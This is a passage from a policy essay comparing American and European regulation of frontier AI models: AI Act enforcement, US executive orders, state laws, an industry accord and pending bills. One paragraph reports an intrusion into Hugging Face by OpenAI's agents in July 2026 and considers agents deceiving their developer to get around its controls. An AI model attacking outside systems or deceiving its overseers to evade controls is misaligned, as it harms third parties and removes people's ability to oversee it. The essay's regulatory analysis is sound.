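Article 111(3) also explains part of the slow start, because it gives providers of older models until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so it has until then to make that model comply. It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, so that model had to comply from its release.

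The Commission may therefore be able to act now on some of a company's models but not on others. If it does nothing about missing documentation for an older model, that is not yet evidence of lenient enforcement.

### Staff and expertise

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wanted the office to concentrate them on the few companies developing the most capable models.

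The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, the two teams together would have:

34 + 38 + 38 = 110 people

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its figure is not a neutral estimate. The AI Office also oversees AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, so some of the new staff will probably have to work on those.

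A small staff matters much more for judging whether a company has tested its model properly for biological or cyber risks than for requesting missing training summaries, where the evidence is public. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims independently, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

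The Commission has responded partly by seeking outside help. Besides the scientific panel, it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German article based on reporting by the technology site Heise.

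These steps are sensible but do not fully answer the objection. Outside experts can find a flaw in a model, but officials still have to turn the finding into a legal case that survives a challenge by a large company's lawyers. It is also hard to judge how useful the test environments are until the Commission has used one for a formal evaluation. For now, the office looks able to pursue a few serious cases at a time, but much less able to check every provider's claims in depth.

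### Pressure from the United States

Most of the leading providers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could become a trade dispute. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest online platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* warns that the new AI Act powers could worsen already tense relations.

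The Commission denies that it will hold back on enforcement. According to Bot Mutiny, Virkkunen said in October that it was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. Such a statement is easy to make, so the fine on Google is better evidence. It suggests that the Commission will penalize a powerful American company even when it can expect the president to retaliate.

The fine doesn't settle whether the Commission would enforce the AI Act despite the threat of tariffs. The Commission had years to build its cases under the Digital Markets Act, whereas nobody has yet tested the legal limits of its powers over AI models. If it feared tariffs, it could extend its dialogues with a company or accept weak commitments instead of ordering a withdrawal, without openly refusing to enforce the Act. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was acting out of patience or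 fear.

Before enforcement began, Touzet told Soares that its first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Enforcement began on 2 August, so that period ends in early February 2027. Four months in, the Commission had quickly questioned many companies, including the largest American ones. This is evidence against the view that it is too frightened to act, but asking questions is also the step least likely to provoke the US government. A more informative test will come if the answers show a clear breach by an American company and the Commission has to decide whether to order changes or impose a fine.

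## What the differences show about American and European regulation

A common explanation for these differences is that the United States regulates AI through national security and otherwise trusts markets, while the EU regulates it through product safety and fundamental rights. A rival one is that each government used the legal powers it had. On this view, the order looked like a security measure because a defense statute was the strongest tool available to the president, and the AI Act looks like a market law because the EU's treaties let it legislate for the internal market.

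The two texts can't show which explanation is right, because both explanations predict texts much like these. Better evidence comes from how the two governments regulate other dangerous products, how European governments argued over the rules for general-purpose AI models, and what American presidents and legislatures have done since January 2025.

### The explanation from regulatory traditions

Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor, gives the best-known version of the common explanation. In *Digital Empires* (2023), she describes the American approach to digital technology as market-driven. It favors free speech and innovation and limits the government's role, with national security as the main exception. She calls the European approach rights-driven because it uses law to protect individuals and democracy from powerful companies. Bradford doesn't treat these models as permanent, and she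 thought American opinion was already moving toward the European one.

The order and the AI Act seem to fit her account well. The order relied on a defense statute, confidential reports and a list of security risks. The Act relies on market access, risk management and fines, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights.

If traditions explain these features, we should expect American legislators to avoid imposing binding safety duties on developers even when they are free to write any law they like, and European governments to agree fairly easily that such duties are needed.

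Some legal scholars doubt that "rights-driven" describes the AI Act well. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue in *The EU AI Act: A Medley of Product Safety and Fundamental Rights?* (2023) that the Act tries to protect rights with methods designed for product safety, and that these methods are poorly suited to the task. An inspector can check whether a machine meets a technical standard, but it is harder to check whether a decision violates someone's rights, because the answer usually depends on the circumstances and on competing interests.

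The label fits the model rules even less well. Signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess four risks. Three of them closely match the order's examples, and none of the four is discrimination.

It is also doubtful that either side has a consistent tradition. *The Reality of Precaution* (Wiener et al., 2011) compared American and European regulation of 100 risks, chosen at random from a list of nearly 3,000, between 1970 and 2004. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States over the period, but neither was stricter on every risk. Europe was more cautious about hormones in beef, for example, and the United States about fine particles in the air. A general American preference for markets is therefore a weak guide to how the country will treat a particular danger.

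### The explanation from legal powers

The rival explanation is that the differences reflect President Biden's limited legal authority in October 2023. Congress had passed no new statute on AI models, so he used section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

Most of the order's supposedly American features follow from that choice. The questions concerned security because the statute did. The reports were confidential partly because section 705 restricts publication, and the order required no tests because section 705 grants a power to gather information.

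The order's sections on civil rights, consumers and workers support this reading, because they mostly directed agencies to write guidance or use powers they already had. A year earlier the White House had published the nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for protection against algorithmic discrimination. The administration was evidently interested in rights, but it had no new statute that would let it require model developers to protect them.

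American law also regulates some products more strictly than the AI Act regulates models. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, an airliner needs a certificate from the aviation regulator before it carries passengers, and a nuclear power plant needs a license to operate. The AI Act doesn't require a provider to get approval before releasing a model. For medical devices, the American system is arguably more state-centered than the European one, since the FDA itself approves the riskiest devices, whereas in Europe the certifying bodies are often private companies.

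Bradford's defenders could answer that Congress tends to license products only after a disaster. Drug law fits that pattern, since Congress began to require safety reviews of new drugs in 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. But Congress required licenses for civilian reactors in 1954, before any commercial plant had opened. Reactor licensing also fits the security half of the common explanation, since the technology came out of the atomic bomb program.

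Legal powers explain what a president did without a new statute, but not why Congress hadn't passed one. Most members may have preferred to leave AI to the market. But a bill can also fail when a majority wants it, because ordinary bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

### The dispute over Europe's model rules

Chapter V departs from European product-safety practice because it regulates models whose uses their providers can't list in advance. Tradition alone would probably have produced rules for finished products built with AI, as in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

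In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU AI Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, because the risk lies in how people apply it. For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model's abilities and limits. The governments proposed no penalties at first but were willing to consider them later if companies repeatedly broke the code.

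The French and German governments feared that binding rules would hold back Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were trying to compete with much larger American companies.

The three countries had about 47 percent of the EU's population, well above the 35 percent needed to block a law in the Council. But a blocking group must also include at least four governments, so they needed one more. The Parliament, whose consent was also necessary, insisted on binding rules. The agreement of 9 December 2023 made the duties binding but kept part of the three governments' idea by giving codes of practice a role in showing compliance. All 27 member states supported the final text in February 2024.

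This episode counts against the common explanation. Governments representing nearly half of all Europeans wanted something close to the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained that July. The Parliament's victory over them is some evidence of a strong European commitment to rights, but the Parliament could win only because the treaties gave it an equal say in the legislation, which no American supporter of binding rules had in the drafting of an executive order.

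The July 2026 amendments also fit poorly with the rights-driven account. They postponed the rules that protect job applicants and others against unfair decisions, but not the duties on model providers. The delay had practical reasons, but these are not the priorities one would expect from a government that put individual rights first.

### Executive orders under President Trump

President Trump's first major attempt to control other AI rules targeted the states. *Executive Order 14365*, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains.

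Trump took this route because Congress had refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Trump used lawsuits and grant conditions. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order sought lighter regulation, which supports the market half of the common explanation. It also supports the rival explanation, because for the second time a president who lacked a statute on AI relied on powers that existed for other purposes.

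Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), returned to the subject of Biden's order. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies through classified tests of cyber abilities. The order expressly does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

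Section 705 was as available to Trump in 2026 as it had been to Biden in 2023, so Trump could have required reports in this order and chose not to. His preferences therefore explain the difference better than his legal powers do. The choice fits a market-driven tradition, but it also fits the simpler explanation that two presidents from different parties disagreed. A national tradition common to both should have produced more similar orders.

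The government has also used compulsory measures alongside the voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) adds that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. In the same period, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. De Mooy thinks that companies cooperated because resisting would probably have been worse for them.

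One would not expect a market-driven government to shut down a leading company's product. The Commission, which supposedly regulates more heavily, does not appear to have ordered any model off the European market by early December 2026. The shutdown supports the security half of the common explanation, but it also fits the rival explanation, because export control was another existing power that the government could apply to a problem Congress had not addressed.

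The main difference here is that companies can know more in advance in Europe than in the United States. The AI Act's criteria are public, and a provider has the right to respond before most measures are taken. The American framework, which officials finalized in August, was still secret when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on it in September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system".

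De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release, but she objects to the secrecy. The government has long published technical limits in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its own testing methods classified. She proposes a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability. The revoked order set such a threshold at 10^26 operations.

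### State laws for frontier developers

State laws provide the best test of the two explanations. A state legislature has a general power to protect health and safety, so it doesn't need to rely on a defense statute. If a lack of legal power shaped the order, state laws should look more like ordinary safety regulation.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report before releasing a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, the same month Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

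| Text | Computing threshold | Company size | First report of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | No minimum | No duty |
| AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | No minimum | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
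| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours |

The order's threshold has therefore remained in use after the order was revoked. A 2025 Senate bill also used it, with the same reference to "integer or floating-point operations", according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. American legislators didn't adopt the European figure, and they added a revenue test that neither the order nor Chapter V contains. In California, a small company that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have fewer duties than a large one.

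The state laws also cover a narrower range of harms than the AI Act. In the version that Counsel Stack reproduces, California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law's examples are similar to the order's and include help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control. It would not cover discrimination by a model.

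The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much the definitions of a reportable incident matter. California treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The attack also seems to have caused far less damage than California's $1 billion threshold. California would probably have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's Code, by contrast, includes serious cyberattacks in its list of reportable incidents.

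The form of the state laws supports the explanation based on legal powers, because American legislators did require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents when they had the power to do so. The content of the laws gives some support to the common explanation, because legislators concentrated on mass casualties and left out most of the European list of rights even though they could have included them.

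Colorado is a partial exception. Its AI Act of 2024 was meant to prevent discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and loans, which shows that some American legislators want to regulate AI to protect rights, as European legislators do. But Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notice to consumers.

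Views on AI regulation also don't strictly follow party lines. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill with the 10^26 threshold, public safety plans and a 15-day deadline for incident reports. It passed a House committee without opposition. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

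### The White House accord and the new Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of oversight, which Crowell & Moring lists:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor
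- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord names no government auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It is voluntary and says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

The accord is the best recent evidence for the market half of the common explanation, because the president called the approach "self-policing". It is also close to what France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023. Its promises resemble parts of the EU's Code, which requires external evaluation and clear responsibility for risk within the company. Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the Code, which suggests that legal consequences can matter more to a company than what it promises.

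Congress may still replace these promises with duties. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the original version would apply above 10^26 operations. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development would have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with a new official in the Commerce Department. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, even if no one was injured.

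The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and a company that violated either could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation. After 120 days, the maximum fine for a single violation would total $1.2 billion, roughly the European maximum for a company with a turnover of €40 billion.

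One part of the bill is recognizably American in style. The largest developers would have to hire licensed organizations to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. American agencies have weighed costs against benefits since the 1980s. The AI Act does not require this weighing, and the Code calls for each company to define the risks it would accept.

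In November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027. Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, but the revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

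Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would go further than the AI Act in one respect, by making developers give the NSA access to certain models before release. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Such a review is close to a license, so the bill contradicts the idea that Americans leave AI to markets. But it gives the review to an intelligence agency, which fits the security half of the common explanation well.

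Neither bill is likely to pass quickly. Lau and colleagues put the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need:

- 60 − 56 = 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster
- 67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators to override a veto
- 290 − 259 = 31 Republican representatives to override a veto, if all 435 members voted

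The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects hearings and document requests to come first and says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. If both chambers passed a bill and Trump vetoed it, most elected legislators would have voted to regulate, so a market-driven tradition would be a poor explanation for the lack of a law. The better explanation would be that American law gives one opponent of regulation a great deal of power to stop it.

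### Whether EU law replaces the order's reports

Under the AI Act, American companies that want to sell their models in Europe must now give the European Commission much of the information that the order required them to give the US government.

| Information | Order 14110 | EU now | US federal government now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training | Compulsory report | Notice of models that will exceed 10^25 FLOP; six-month plans from Code signatories | Voluntary |
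| Custody of the weights | Compulsory report | Security measures, but no duty to name holders | Voluntary |
| Red-team results | Compulsory report of any tests run | Compulsory tests and records | Voluntary, with access to the model itself |
| Large computing clusters | Compulsory report | No duty | No duty under either Trump order |

The Act is better than the executive order at producing test results, but worse at locating computing power and tracking copies of a model's weights. It also may not cover a model that an American company uses only in the United States. An intelligence agency might care most about these gaps.

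The United States benefits indirectly from the European rules. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford argues that companies often follow EU rules everywhere when making a separate product for Europe would cost more. Much of the work under Article 55 can't easily be split by region. A company that removes dangerous material from its training data or secures its model's weights does so for American users as well. It could, however, run stricter filters in Europe than in the United States.

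American officials can't get the Commission's files just by asking, because Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share companies' confidential information with foreign regulators only under arrangements that keep it confidential. No such arrangement with Washington for model reports appears to be public. The secret American framework may also prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner lists as an open question.

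In January 2025, the US government lost the prospect of regular information more than an established supply of it, because BIS had carried out one survey and never finished the rule for quarterly reports. The government also kept its authority under section 705. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a way to test a model itself before release, which the earlier order did not. Officials may learn more about a model's cyber abilities from such tests than from a company's own report.

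But the new access depends on developers' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The classified tests that determine which models are covered concern cyber abilities, so a model that was mainly dangerous in biology might never qualify. Executive Order 14110 would have required the developer to report such a model if its training exceeded 10^26 operations.

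Democratic committee leaders in the House are trying to fill part of the gap. They have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. Companies can ignore the request for now, but from January the same members will be able to issue subpoenas.

California already receives some information that the federal government does not. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. BIS proposed the same schedule for its own reports, though California's summaries cover much less. An American company that stayed out of the federal framework and never offered its model in Europe would now report mainly to state officials.
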